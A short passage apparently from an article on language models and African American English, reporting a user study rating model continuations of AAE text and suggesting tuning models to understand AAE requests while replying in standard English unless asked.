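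The quality of the imitation matters too. Sandoval and colleagues also asked 228 Black Americans to rate continuations of AAE texts by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral. On average, the raters did not find the models' writing offensive, and they found it slightly mocking only in Llama's continuations of tweets. These models had been given several examples of real AAE, whereas ChatGPT in the interviews had only the participant's message, so better prompting may explain some of the difference.

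Developers can train a model to understand AAE without training it to write AAE. They could add requests written by AAE speakers to the tuning data, with helpful answers in standard English. Users who want replies in AAE could then ask for them.
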